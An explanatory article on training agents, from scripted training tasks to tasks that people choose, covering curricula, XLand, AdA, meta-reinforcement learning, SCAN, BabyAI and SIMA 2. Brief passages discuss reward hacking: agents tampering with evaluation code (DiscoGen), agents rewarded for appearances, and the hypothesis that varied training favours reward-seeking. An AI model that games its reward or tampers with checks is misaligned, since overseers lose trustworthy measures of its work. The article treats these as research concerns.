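# Teaching Artificial Agents to Do Tasks That People Choose

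## From scripted training tasks to tasks that people choose

An artificial agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a software assistant. Designers commonly train an agent on tasks they have written themselves, with a program to score each attempt. The people who later use the agent will want other things from it, including things no designer thought of. Researchers have studied how to prepare agents for such requests since at least 1950.

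Suppose designers train a household robot in a simulated house to fetch a list of objects, such as a cup, a plate and two forks. A program picks the list and, once the robot finishes, checks whether the objects are on the kitchen table. Then a family buys the robot and tells it to lay the table for a guest, without listing the objects.

The robot acts on that request using its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical settings. In the simulated house, training uses a reward, a number that measures how well the agent did. For example, the reward might be 1 when every listed object is on the table and 0 otherwise. This is a scripted reward, because a program computes it from a rule that the designers wrote in advance. Training an agent from a reward is called reinforcement learning. The agent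 tries actions, and training shifts the policy toward the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

The designers would start with one cup in plain sight and work up to eight objects scattered over three rooms. The training tasks and their order make up the curriculum. Each task comes with an instruction, here the list, which tells the agent what to do. To find out whether the robot has learned to fetch or has only memorised particular lists, the designers keep some lists out of training and use them only for testing. "Two bowls and a ladle" might be one of these held-out tasks.

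Laying the table is new in a stronger sense, because the designers have no program that recognises a well-laid table. Their existing program can score "two bowls and a ladle", but if they listed the right objects for a table, it would give full marks to a heap of plates and forks. The owner is now the instructor, the person who chooses the task and tells the agent what to do. The owner's intent is what he or she wants done, including conditions left unsaid, and the six-word instruction leaves out almost all of them. There should be two places, since the owner will eat too. The plates should be clean, and the laptop that was on the table should not end up on the stove.

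### A scripted Teacher, then human ones

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni of Facebook AI Research proposed preparing a machine for unforeseen requests in two stages. The machine would first learn in a simulated world where programs set and mark every task. People would then take over and teach it whatever they liked. Their standard was that the machine should learn new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. The paper presents a design, illustrated with invented dialogues, and reports no experiments.

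Its simulated world has three actors. The Learner is the agent in training. The Teacher is a program that assigns tasks, gives hints and provides reward. Its script can be crude. It stores a small set of expected responses for each task and rewards the Learner only for behaviour that exactly matches one of them. The Environment is a program that represents the physical world. It resembles an old text adventure game, in which the Learner crosses a grid of cells with walls and water in the way and can pick up objects such as a pear or a mug.

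In "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence", the Learner reads one stream of symbols and writes another, with short prefixes marking who is sending each message and who should receive it. When the Teacher writes "move and look", the Learner has to send the Environment two separate commands, "I move" and "I look", in the more rigid language that the Environment accepts. The Environment replies that the Learner has moved and that there is an apple, and the Learner receives a reward of 1. The channel is this simple so that any new partner, human or machine, can join later without a redesign. The paper acknowledges that a machine raised on language might lag in skills that people pick up by watching the world around them, and it proposes sending encoded images through the same channel if that becomes a problem.

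Each reward is either 1 or -1, and the Learner receives no reward at most moments. With only two values, human users don't have to decide how large a reward to give, and they can give more by rewarding the Learner several times. The Learner tries to maximize its average reward over time, so it benefits from working quickly without a special rule for speed. A Learner that completes a task worth 1 in four steps averages 0.25 per step, while one that needs ten steps averages 0.1. Rewards should also become rarer as the Learner moves up through levels of increasingly composite tasks. The authors thought explicit reward could stop completely by the Learner's "adulthood".

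They called the question of when people should take over an open one for experiment, and saw risks in switching too late or too early. A simulated world may exaggerate some arbitrary difficulties and leave out others that are common in real life, so it could be important to bring in reality fairly soon. But they thought it would be pointless, and perhaps badly misleading, to put people in front of a Learner that could not yet handle the basic problems.

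In one imagined example of people choosing the tasks, a machine assists Alice, an elderly woman who lives alone. Her son Bob tells it that her doctor says she needs to move for at least an hour a day, and asks it to make sure she gets enough exercise. The next day the machine asks Alice whether she feels like some light exercise. She agrees to fifteen minutes at most, so it finds her a fifteen-minute yoga video online. Some hours later, Alice mentions that she is going out for groceries. The machine looks up the average walking speed of elderly people and the distances to nearby shops, then suggests that she walk to a market about 45 minutes away and back in total, which together with the yoga makes an hour.

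Nobody wrote a training task called "keep Alice active", and the dialogue contains no reward. The machine has to work out that Bob's request covers every day from now on, that yoga and walking both count, and that a shopping trip is a chance for Alice to be active. It also has to satisfy both Bob and Alice. Alice set a limit of fifteen minutes. The machine treats this as a limit on one session, then proposes three times as much walking on the same day. A real Alice might have meant the limit for the whole day, and the example doesn't show how the machine would find out.

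### The contrast with hand-programmed systems

The 2015 proposal for a scripted Teacher in a toy world acknowledges an obvious objection, which is that earlier AI programs had also worked in small artificial worlds and had never moved beyond them. The best known is SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) described in detail in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. A person typed English sentences, and a simulated robot with one hand and one eye moved toy blocks about a table, answered questions about what it had done, and asked for clarification when its programs could not settle what a sentence meant. Winograd wanted people to be able to talk to a computer as they talk to a research assistant or a secretary, which is close to the aim of the 2015 proposal.

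The difference is that Winograd wrote the system's grammar, word meanings and knowledge about blocks by hand, as programs. Users could add simple facts in English, and even preferences, such as a liking for blocks that are not red, but anything much beyond that required a programmer. Winograd estimated that a new type of modifying clause might take as many as a dozen small additions at different places in the grammar. Winograd also wanted users to be able to say that the robot should clear off the top of a block before picking it up, and to have the system revise its own procedure accordingly. This would have required the system to treat its own programs as data it could change, which Winograd left for future work.

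Mikolov and colleagues blamed hand-written knowledge for the failure of such programs outside their toy worlds. Programmers had to write more of it as conditions became more realistic, until the work became infeasible. They saw a related limit in the voice assistants of 2015, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. Developers could list the most frequent uses, pick those that current technology could handle, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight, and build a solution for each, but the assistant would then cover only a varied but fixed set of tasks. A robot built this way could lay a table or pack a picnic only after its maker had released an update with a function for that task.

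The 2015 plan, by contrast, uses scripts to train the Learner to pick up new tasks quickly, from few examples, by combining skills it already has. The scripts are not meant to cover what users would ask for. Designers would write the initial environment and would write no more scripts after the handover. The plan compares this training to primary-school mathematics, where practising on artificial problems prepares pupils to cope with real ones.

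If that is the purpose, a high score on the training tasks proves little. The paper proposes counting how many new tasks a Learner accomplishes in a fixed amount of time, and holding a public competition on tasks considerably different from those used in development. For example, the Teacher might speak another language, or a Learner with no experience of commerce might have to buy and sell. The paper also rejects the usual practice of judging only the finished policy, because this ignores how many attempts the machine needed. A robot that has to be shown a laid table ten thousand times is of little use to its owner, even if it eventually lays the table well.

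### What the authors left as conjecture

All this depends on the Learner being able to combine skills it already has to do a new task, which the paper had no means of testing. The paper gives no concrete design for the Learner, only properties it should have, and says that the methods of the time could not store learned skills and recombine them. It was hoped that a Learner able to search, pick things up, find its way home and count to two could bring home one apple and two bananas the first time anyone asked. The Teacher might then name the whole errand "prepare breakfast" and use that name from then on, with no further training.

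In the household robot example, the robot can recombine old skills to prepare breakfast, which consists of fetching tasks, but not to lay a table. Laying a table also requires arranging objects around the places where people will sit, and the robot has never practised arranging anything. It would have to learn that part from its owner. The plan assumes that training on other tasks has made the robot quick to learn, which is a stronger assumption than that it can chain old skills together.

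Early evidence was discouraging. *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017) restated the plan and reduced it to a set of small text exercises, in which a machine reads the description of a letter pattern and then either judges whether a string fits it or writes one that does. The paper conjectured that existing methods could not solve even these exercises without astronomical numbers of examples. That year GoodAI, a research company in Prague, ran a competition with training tasks derived from them. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the goal was for agents to learn to solve unseen problems efficiently, however skilled they were at familiar ones. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reported over 500 registrations and 13 submissions. No agent solved the entire set of evaluation tasks, and the jury chose no winner. A contest of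 about six months with 13 submissions cannot refute a research programme, but no entrant had a Learner that was ready to move on from scripted tasks, so the contest gave no evidence about what happens when human teachers take over.

The handover also changes the source of the reward. In the simulation, the Teacher compares each response with its stored answers, instantly and as often as training requires. The robot's owner has no stored answers. He or she can recognise a well-laid table of a kind never seen before, which the exact-match Teacher cannot do, but will not judge a hundred thousand attempts. Human reward can therefore replace scripted reward only if the Learner needs very little of it, and the authors assumed that schooling would achieve this. In 2018 the paper *BabyAI* introduced a platform of 19 graded levels for teaching agents a simplified English. It still reported that interactive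 training by people might need substantial research because learning methods used data inefficiently.

Mikolov and colleagues also assumed that a person's rewards would steer the machine toward what that person wants. They put its motivation under users' direct control, treated the matter as settled, and considered any discussion of the "friendliness" of AI premature. But an owner who gives a reward after glancing at the table from the doorway is rewarding the machine for making the table look right from there, which may not be what the owner wants.

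In this proposal, words would largely replace explicit rewards once the machine was in use. When a user says "No, don't do this again", the machine would connect the sentence with the prospect of negative reward and change course, even without receiving a numerical reward. A similar idea appears in the closing pages of Turing (1950), which propose building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Turing saw that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be painfully slow, because the number of signals limits how much information the pupil can receive. A signal with two values carries at most one bit, so singling out one table arrangement among 1,024 takes at least ten signals (2 to the tenth power is 1,024), while a single sentence can describe the arrangement. Turing proposed using rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, after which it would need far fewer rewards.

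Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged their debt to Turing but said they differed from him on one point. They wrote that Turing expected the child machine to be largely programmed, and they cited an estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years. In Turing's paper, that estimate is for the opposite plan of programming the adult machine directly. Turing introduced the child machine as a quicker approach and hoped it would have rather little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so the two proposals are more alike than Mikolov and colleagues suggest.

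A rebuke poses different problems from an order, however. For "don't do this again" to work as reward, the machine must connect the words with punishment and work out what "this" refers to. Suppose the owner says it after the robot has set a wine glass for a guest who does not drink. The robot might stop setting out wine glasses altogether, or only for that guest. A reward of -1 would be just as ambiguous, so words improve on numbers only when the machine can use the rest of what people say, such as "she doesn't drink". Baroni and colleagues included purely verbal feedback in their 2017 requirements, but in their exercises a program supplies it in fixed phrases and gives a correct answer after every mistake. Owners cannot be relied on to use fixed phrases or to correct every mistake.

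Getting from the fetching robot to one that an owner can teach takes several kinds of work, roughly in this order. Designers choose training tasks whose skills carry over to other tasks, train the agent to follow instructions, and use human judgement where the scripted reward doesn't match what they intended. They then equip the agent to resolve ambiguous requests and to learn from corrections during use. Finally, they test what the agent has learned to pursue, because a robot that lays a table perfectly may be following the instruction or repeating its training, and may be trying to satisfy its owner or only whatever scores its work.

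## Designing training tasks whose skills carry over

The 2015 proposal for a scripted Teacher includes a series of exercises meant to teach skills that the Learner can reuse in other tasks. The exercises begin with copying a command and end with errands such as finding someone who will trade two apples for a banana.

### The exercises of the 2015 proposal

In an early exercise, the Teacher tells the Learner to send the Environment the command "I move". The Learner starts by emitting random characters, which earn nothing. It first produces the right command at the end of a string of random characters. The Teacher rewards it anyway, and the Learner later finds that the command alone is enough. At this stage, the Learner can earn every reward without knowing what moving is.

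The next exercises link commands to their effects. The Learner now earns a reward only if it translates the instruction correctly and the commands also work. For example, when told to "move, turn right and move", the Learner sends three correct commands, but the Teacher withholds the reward because a barrier blocks the last step.

Mikolov and colleagues then made the orders vaguer, so that the Learner would have to generalise over actions and objects. The Teacher says "pick an object", but the Environment's language has no word for objects in general. The Learner therefore tries the names it knows, failing with the apple and then succeeding with the pear. Once the Teacher has taught it to look, it can look first and name the pear straight away. It should still keep trial and error, which also works in the dark.

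The Teacher then names composite skills. It says "move and move", rewards the result and supplies the name "move two times". After a few such pairs, the Learner should be able to turn left three times with little further practice. "Find an apple" is harder to teach this way. The Teacher says "move and look", and the Learner sees grass. The Teacher repeats the order, and this time the Learner sees an apple. The Teacher then rewards the Learner and tells it that this was finding an apple.

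The Learner might conclude that finding an apple means moving and looking twice or, correctly, that it means moving and looking until an apple appears. The paper notes this ambiguity and calls for several examples of different lengths. An example in which the apple appears only after the third round distinguishes the two readings, because a Learner that stops after two rounds still sees grass. But that example also fits a third reading, in which the Learner keeps going until anything other than grass appears. To rule this out, the Teacher has to include an example in which something else, such as a pear, appears before the apple. The table gives the number of rounds each reading requires.

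| What the Learner would see | "Do it twice" | "Until you see an apple" | "Until you see anything but grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple after round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple after round 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Pear after round 1, apple after round 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If a script always put the apple two rounds away, all three Learners would get full marks, and the designer could not tell from the scores which had learned to find apples. The same problem arises with the household robot if cups are the only white objects in its simulated house, because fetching a cup and fetching something white then earn the same reward.

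### Choosing the order

A designer can fix the order of the tasks in advance, let the agent cycle through a fixed pool, or have a program generate tasks during training. Mikolov and colleagues doubted that anyone could rank tasks by difficulty without knowing the learner. They grouped related tasks into levels and let the Learner find its own path through each level. *CommAI-env*, the software platform built for their plan, presents instances of all its tasks in random order.

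Experiments on the *BabyAI* platform, set in a simple grid of rooms, gave some support to that doubt. In one level, the agent has to go to a named object somewhere in a maze. An agent trained from scratch needed 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations to master it. An agent that had first learned to go to named objects in a single room needed only 183,000 to 216,000. But an agent that had first learned to reach the only object in a maze needed 444,000 to 602,000, more than one trained from scratch. *BabyAI* calls this result counter-intuitive. A likely reason is that an agent can reach a lone object without reading the instruction, and then has to unlearn the habit of ignoring it.

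A program can also choose the order by watching the scores. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, proposed that an agent should practise the task on which it is improving fastest, that is, the one with the steepest learning curve. In the simplest version, the program notes how much the score on a task has changed since the last practice and updates a running average:

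new average = α × latest change + (1 − α) × old average

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old changes fade from the average. The program usually picks the task with the highest average. Occasionally it picks a random task, in case the agent has started to improve on other tasks.

Suppose the household robot fetches one cup successfully 95% of the time, has improved from 40% to 55% with two objects, and always fails with eight. The program will have it practise with two. If its success with one cup then falls to 75% for lack of practice, that task has the larger change. Matiisen and colleagues used the size of the change whether success rose or fell, so the program would have the robot practise fetching one cup again.

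They tested this on a network learning to add nine-digit numbers, where the automatic curriculum beat the best hand-made one. In a variant where the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and choosing tasks at random did nearly as well. They also trained an agent in the video game Minecraft to cross up to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent trained only on the four-room version made no progress. The automatic curriculum worked about as well as a hand-tuned schedule, so its main benefit there was avoiding the tuning.

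The method has no basis for choosing tasks until some score begins to rise. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) reports a run in which the agent spent 66% of its practice on the two harder of three tasks while it still scored zero on the easiest, the same split that random choice would have given. Later the agent spent 90% of its practice on two tasks it had already learned. The paper's remedy needs an ordering of the tasks as an input, so it again depends on the designer's judgement.

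Owners may be able to supply some of that judgement. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2018), non-experts chose practice tasks for an agent in a puzzle world similar to the box-pushing game Sokoban. The agent performed better overall with their curricula than when it learned the final task from scratch, even when the participants had no feedback on how good their curricula were. This is encouraging for handing training over to human teachers, although choosing among prepared tasks is easier than inventing them.

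### Generating tasks by program

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had a program create training tasks, because reordering a list of tasks adds no variety to it. Their paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground where each task combines a landscape, a set of players and a goal for each player. The goals use a few relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay unseen. The agent receives its own goal in this formal language and earns a reward of 1 for each time step at which the goal holds. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

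Many randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The system filtered them by having the agent play each candidate task ten times and comparing the results with ten games of random actions. It kept a task if random play did badly and the agent reliably did better but rarely scored high. As the agent improved, harder tasks passed the filter. The early agents also earned reward for achieving a goal, undoing it and achieving it again, which made them explore. Without the filter and this extra reward, agents learned no meaningful behaviour.

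Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 held-out tasks, and it earned some reward in 95% of them, including every one that people could solve. This measure is lenient, since reward in a single time step is enough to count. They also compared the agent's score on each task with the best score that a mix of trained agents had achieved. Its median score was 112% of that benchmark, and it reached at least 82% on nine tasks in ten. It also did well at a version of Capture the Flag, which it had not played in training.

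All the goals in XLand, including the held-out ones, are built from the same short list of relations, and a program can check whether each goal has been met. The results therefore show that skills carry over to new combinations of familiar conditions, which is like asking the household robot to fetch "two bowls and a ladle". They do not show whether skills carry over to goals that nobody has written a formula for, such as a well-laid table.

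### Learning to learn a new task

A robot in an unfamiliar house also has to discover things that its instructions leave out, such as which cupboard holds the cups. Researchers train this ability directly in meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent practises learning new tasks. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a general objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

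J(θ) = E[ G(K+1) + G(K+2) + … + G(H) ]

Here θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. A program draws a task at random, and the agent makes H attempts at it, using what it learned in earlier attempts. G(i) is the total reward from attempt i, and E is the average over tasks and chance events. Rewards from the first K attempts don't count, so the agent can use those attempts to explore. If K is 0, the agent has to explore during attempts that count.

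Suppose a robot has to deliver a cup that is always in the same one of four cupboards. In one attempt it has time either to open one cupboard and deliver the cup if it is there, for a reward of 1, or to look into all four and deliver nothing. If it is trained on single attempts, it should guess, because guessing earns 0.25 on average and looking earns 0. Over three attempts that all count, a robot that guesses and remembers the results earns 1.5 on average, while one that spends the first attempt looking earns 2. Training over several attempts therefore rewards exploration that training on single attempts discourages.

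Beck and colleagues point out that training takes much more data, because the agent is learning a learning procedure, and that this procedure may work badly on tasks unlike those used in training. They write that their example of a robot chef that adapts to any kitchen is still an aspiration.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the method on a very large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, trained in an extended XLand with rules about how objects interact. For instance, if a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The system could hide some or all of these rules, so the agent had to experiment. AdA had one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each at every training task, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

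The team compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not trained on. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. AdA typically tried combinations of objects, found one that worked and then carried it out faster. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people couldn't, probably because those needed complex control. The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

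AdA adapted within minutes, but only after 100 billion training steps, which is more than a century of play at normal speed. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on held-out tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million, and the gap was wider for larger networks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the research leading to AdA, likewise concludes that the network overfits if the pool is too small. Automatically choosing tasks at the edge of AdA's ability also worked much better than sampling tasks evenly.

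Later environments made such experiments possible with less computing power and extended them to new domains. XLand-MiniGrid reduces XLand to a flat grid and runs thousands of copies on one graphics processor. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as hiding both the goal and the rules from the agent, which gets a single reward at the end if it meets the goal. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) studies social dilemmas among several agents in changing environments. According to the paper, too little research has examined how agents based on language models infer hidden rules and adapt to them.

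*DiscoGen* (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. In one of its generated tasks, an agent has to write two missing parts of a learning program. The agent can try them in two training environments before the system tests the program in others. Before the final test, the system overwrites any changes the agent made to the rest of the code, to prevent tampering with the evaluation. An agent that aims at whatever earns reward can do well on every task in such a varied set, so varied training might favour reward-seeking, though this is still a hypothesis.

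### Recombining known parts

*CommAI-env* expected a good Learner to build on skills it already had. For example, a Learner that could count and could link objects to their properties should quickly learn to count an object's properties. Baroni and colleagues also expected a Learner that could recognise strings fitting a pattern to learn much faster how to write them. These were design aims, and the evidence on recombining skills came from other experiments.

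*BabyAI* measured how much teaching it takes to learn a language made of reusable parts. Its instructions combine four actions (go to, pick up, open and put next to) with colours, objects, places and words such as "then" and "after", giving about 2.48 × 10^19 possibilities. To reach 99% success at going to a red ball among other objects, an agent needed 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations. A person giving one every ten seconds would need at least three and a half 40-hour weeks. An agent learning from reward instead needed 261,000 to 334,000 attempts. On the last level, which requires all the skills together, an agent trained on a million demonstrations succeeded 77% of the time.

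The original *BabyAI* paper estimated that learning with a human teacher would become realistic only if agents needed at least a thousand times less data. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) improved the agent's network and raised success on the last level to 90.4%. Learning from reward became at most three times more data-efficient, so most of the thousandfold gap remained.

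In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Lake and Baroni used a simpler test of recombination that involved no navigation or vision. Their dataset, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands such as "walk left twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. Networks trained on a random sample of the commands got more than 99% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with many commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person would know at once what "jump twice" meant, but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right.

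The high score on the random sample was therefore misleading, because the networks had already seen each word in many similar combinations. The household robot's designers should hold out whole kinds of combination from training, such as every instruction that pairs "ladle" with a number, as well as individual lists.

Five years later, Lake and Baroni changed the curriculum in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a network on a long series of small puzzles, each with a few worked examples that it had to use to interpret new commands. Memorising word meanings didn't help, because they changed from one puzzle to the next. This practice taught the network to recombine words, and it got more than 99% right on the "jump" test, but it still failed when the answers were longer than those in training.

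Language models have since handled the longer sequences too. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an OpenAI model 14 examples that showed how to break a command into simpler ones and solve those in turn. The model got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the long commands. With examples that only showed step-by-step reasoning, it got 16%. SCAN is therefore no longer a hard test for language models, and much stronger models have appeared since. But web text contains "jump" in many combinations, so the success of a model trained on it doesn't show that the model could have learned to recombine the word from the 2018 networks' training data alone.

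### What pretraining on human text supplies

The 2015 plan put reading late in the curriculum. The Learner would first acquire simple language from the Teacher, then learn to read ordinary text and pick up subtler meanings from large amounts of it. Developers of language models reversed this order. They first pretrain a network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, then train it to follow instructions or act. DeepMind's later game-playing agent SIMA 2, for example, builds on a pretrained model.

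Predicting text well requires much of what the scripted exercises were meant to teach. A network can learn from ordinary usage that "three times" applies to turning as well as walking, that apples and pears are both objects, and that finding an apple means searching until there is one. *CommAI-env* gives an idea of how much this helps. People can try its tasks in English or in an optional mode that replaces every word with a nonsense word. The tasks look almost trivial in English, but with nonsense words a person has to start from scratch, as the Learner would. A pretrained model, like a person, can start from the English version.

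An agent that knows the language can also adapt without trial runs when the instruction contains what it needs. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) proposes a method that uses a new task's written description to adjust a policy to it. But if the owner has forgotten where the cups are, the robot has to look for them, and pretraining has prepared agents poorly for this kind of search.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, with its extended reasoning switched off. On a simulated shopping site, the model succeeded 1.4% of the time on the first attempt and 2.3% within three attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning with one standard method, those figures rose to 67.6% and 69.1%, so the model had learned to shop but gained almost nothing from a second or third attempt.

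The researchers then trained the model over three attempts in a row. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. Rewards from later attempts counted toward earlier actions at a discount. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised the success rate by 19 percentage points on the shopping site and by 14 and 11 points in the games Minesweeper and Sokoban.

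Those gains might not carry over to other kinds of task. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five text games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and tested them on two others, Mastermind and finding a way through an unknown maze. The reward was the number of successes in three attempts. On the new games, a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since both involve guessing a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. The maze result is better evidence that the model had learned how to explore.

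Text also doesn't show how words relate to an agent's own movements. A model may have learned from etiquette guides that the fork goes to the left of the plate, but it still needs training to turn that knowledge into motor commands for a particular robot arm.

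## Training the agent to act on instructions

An agent learns how words relate to its own movements from practice that includes both. Designers usually start with demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task, and pair each one with an instruction such as "bring a cup". The aim is an instruction-conditioned policy. Such a policy receives the instruction along with its observations, and it should act differently when the instruction changes. In symbols, it is

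π(a | o, I)

This is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o and has instruction I. For the household robot, o might be the last few camera images and a might be a small movement of the arm.

### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

Imitation learning makes the recorded actions more probable. It adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the imitation loss:

L(θ) = average of −log π_θ(a | o, I)

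The average covers every step of every demonstration. If the person in the recording moved left and the policy gave that movement a probability of 0.5, the loss at that step is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

A policy can reach a low loss without using the instruction, even though the instruction appears in the formula. Suppose all the cup demonstrations come from a blue kitchen and all the plate demonstrations from a yellow one. A policy that recognises only the kitchen predicts the movements as well as one that understands "cup" and "plate", so both have the same loss. The difference shows only when someone asks for a plate in the blue kitchen and the robot brings a cup.

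Designers can make the instruction useful for predicting actions by recording demonstrations of different instructions in the same scene. Suppose the blue kitchen has cups on the left and plates on the right, with equal numbers of demonstrations for each. A policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each direction even odds when the arm sets off, so its loss at that step is 0.69. Once the arm is moving left, however, the policy can predict the remaining movements from recent images without the instruction. If only one step in 100 depends on the instruction, using it lowers the average loss by about 0.007. Training can easily miss a gain that small while larger ones are available, such as a steadier grip.

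In general, the most that reading the instruction can save is

H(a | o) − H(a | o, I)

where H is the average uncertainty about the next action, given what stands after the bar. The saving is zero with one kitchen per object and grows when the same view can lead to many different requests. Too little variety of this kind is one reason why some trained robots carry on with a familiar task whatever people tell them.

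Training by reward has a similar weakness. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated world of gathering and crafting. To craft a furnace, an agent must first make a wooden pickaxe and collect stone, and many other goals require the same steps. The agent may therefore learn a general routine that satisfies many instructions without learning to follow the particular one it is given.

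Volovikova and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the agent achieves everything the instruction asks for and triggers no other achievements. The agent also has to signal that it has finished, so it cannot keep going until it happens to satisfy the request. Their tests include reworded instructions and new combinations of familiar goals.

### Where the words come from

How words are paired with behaviour also depends on who wrote the words and when. Google DeepMind's SIMA agents, which follow instructions in 3D video games, learned from several kinds of data. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version, now known as SIMA 1, as a shift from mastering individual games to following instructions across many. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that most of the second version's training data was collected from human players.

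Some participants played freely, then described what they had done, matching each description to particular frames. Others worked in pairs, with a "Setter" who watched the game and gave live instructions to a "Solver", who controlled the character. In a third arrangement, a player started from a saved point in the game with a written task such as "Craft a stone axe". Gemini, Google's family of language models, later added more labels to the recordings.

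A description written after a task is recorded can be true and still mislead. For example, a person looking for a cup might open the corner cupboard, find none and pick up a ladle instead. If someone then labels the recording "fetch the ladle", a robot that imitates it learns to look for ladles where a person would look for cups, because the label describes the result of movements made with a different intention.

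In free play, people also tend to do what suits the scene, such as chopping wood in a forest or cooking beside a fire, so the image alone often predicts the action, as the colour of the kitchen did. A Setter can instead ask the Solver to walk past the trees and climb the hill. A language model can cheaply label any amount of play, but its labels too describe behaviour that has already happened, and the model may misinterpret the recording.

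An instruction can cause behaviour only if it comes before the behaviour, as it does with a Setter or a written task. Even then it may not be the cause, since a Solver told to go to the campfire may have been heading there anyway. The SIMA Team claims only that Setter-Solver data is "more causally correct" than data with descriptions added later. The method also takes more labour, because two people are needed to record one person's play.

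### How SIMA 2 learned to act

SIMA 1 could follow hundreds of short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It had learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay data, and it could output only key presses and mouse movements. SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast pretrained model. SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot or game character. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a program converts them into keyboard and mouse commands. Because it outputs words and actions in one stream, it can also talk to the user and write out its reasoning before it acts.

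The team first trained the agent by imitation, using recordings from seven commercial games and three research environments. They cut the recordings into shorter segments, each with a single instruction, and mixed in some of Gemini's pretraining data so the model would keep its general abilities.

Recordings of play contain no reasoning and little conversation. To add them, the team chose a relatively small set of good examples and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write thoughts and dialogue that fitted what was on the screen and what the player did next. The thoughts give plausible reasons, but they were written afterwards and the player may have had others. The examples also included moments when the right action was to do nothing, so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task.

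Written reasoning helps when an instruction is indirect. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. It could also follow instructions in French, German and Chinese, although the instructions in its gameplay data were all in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji and a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. SIMA 2 could interpret these instructions because of Gemini's pretraining, and it learned to walk and chop from the gameplay data.

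The team then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked the result, for instance by reading the text on the screen. Most of the tasks came from participants, whom the team put into random game states and asked to explore and suggest things to do. The team also ran its checking programs over existing recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, and paired each moment with an earlier state. It then removed tasks that a person could not complete within the time limit. Some tasks had extra rewards meant to improve instruction-following.

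People chose many of the tasks, but a script still scored the agent's attempts. The team also tried training in which Gemini set the tasks and scored the attempts, so a learned model replaced the script.

Flash-Lite is fast enough to play a game in real time but reasons less well than larger models, so the team also tried having Gemini Pro watch the recent video at intervals and send instructions to SIMA 2. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the two models worked through the steps and built one. This arrangement is possible because an instruction-conditioned policy can take instructions from another program as easily as from a person.

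### Familiar games and new ones

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in the games it had trained on and came close to the rate of experienced human players. The tests began from saved states that were not in the training data. Where no program could check the result, five people rated each video. Some of the automatic tests required the agent to stop acting once it had finished, or to complete a series of instructions given one at a time. SIMA 2 remained weaker than people at combat and at gathering resources.

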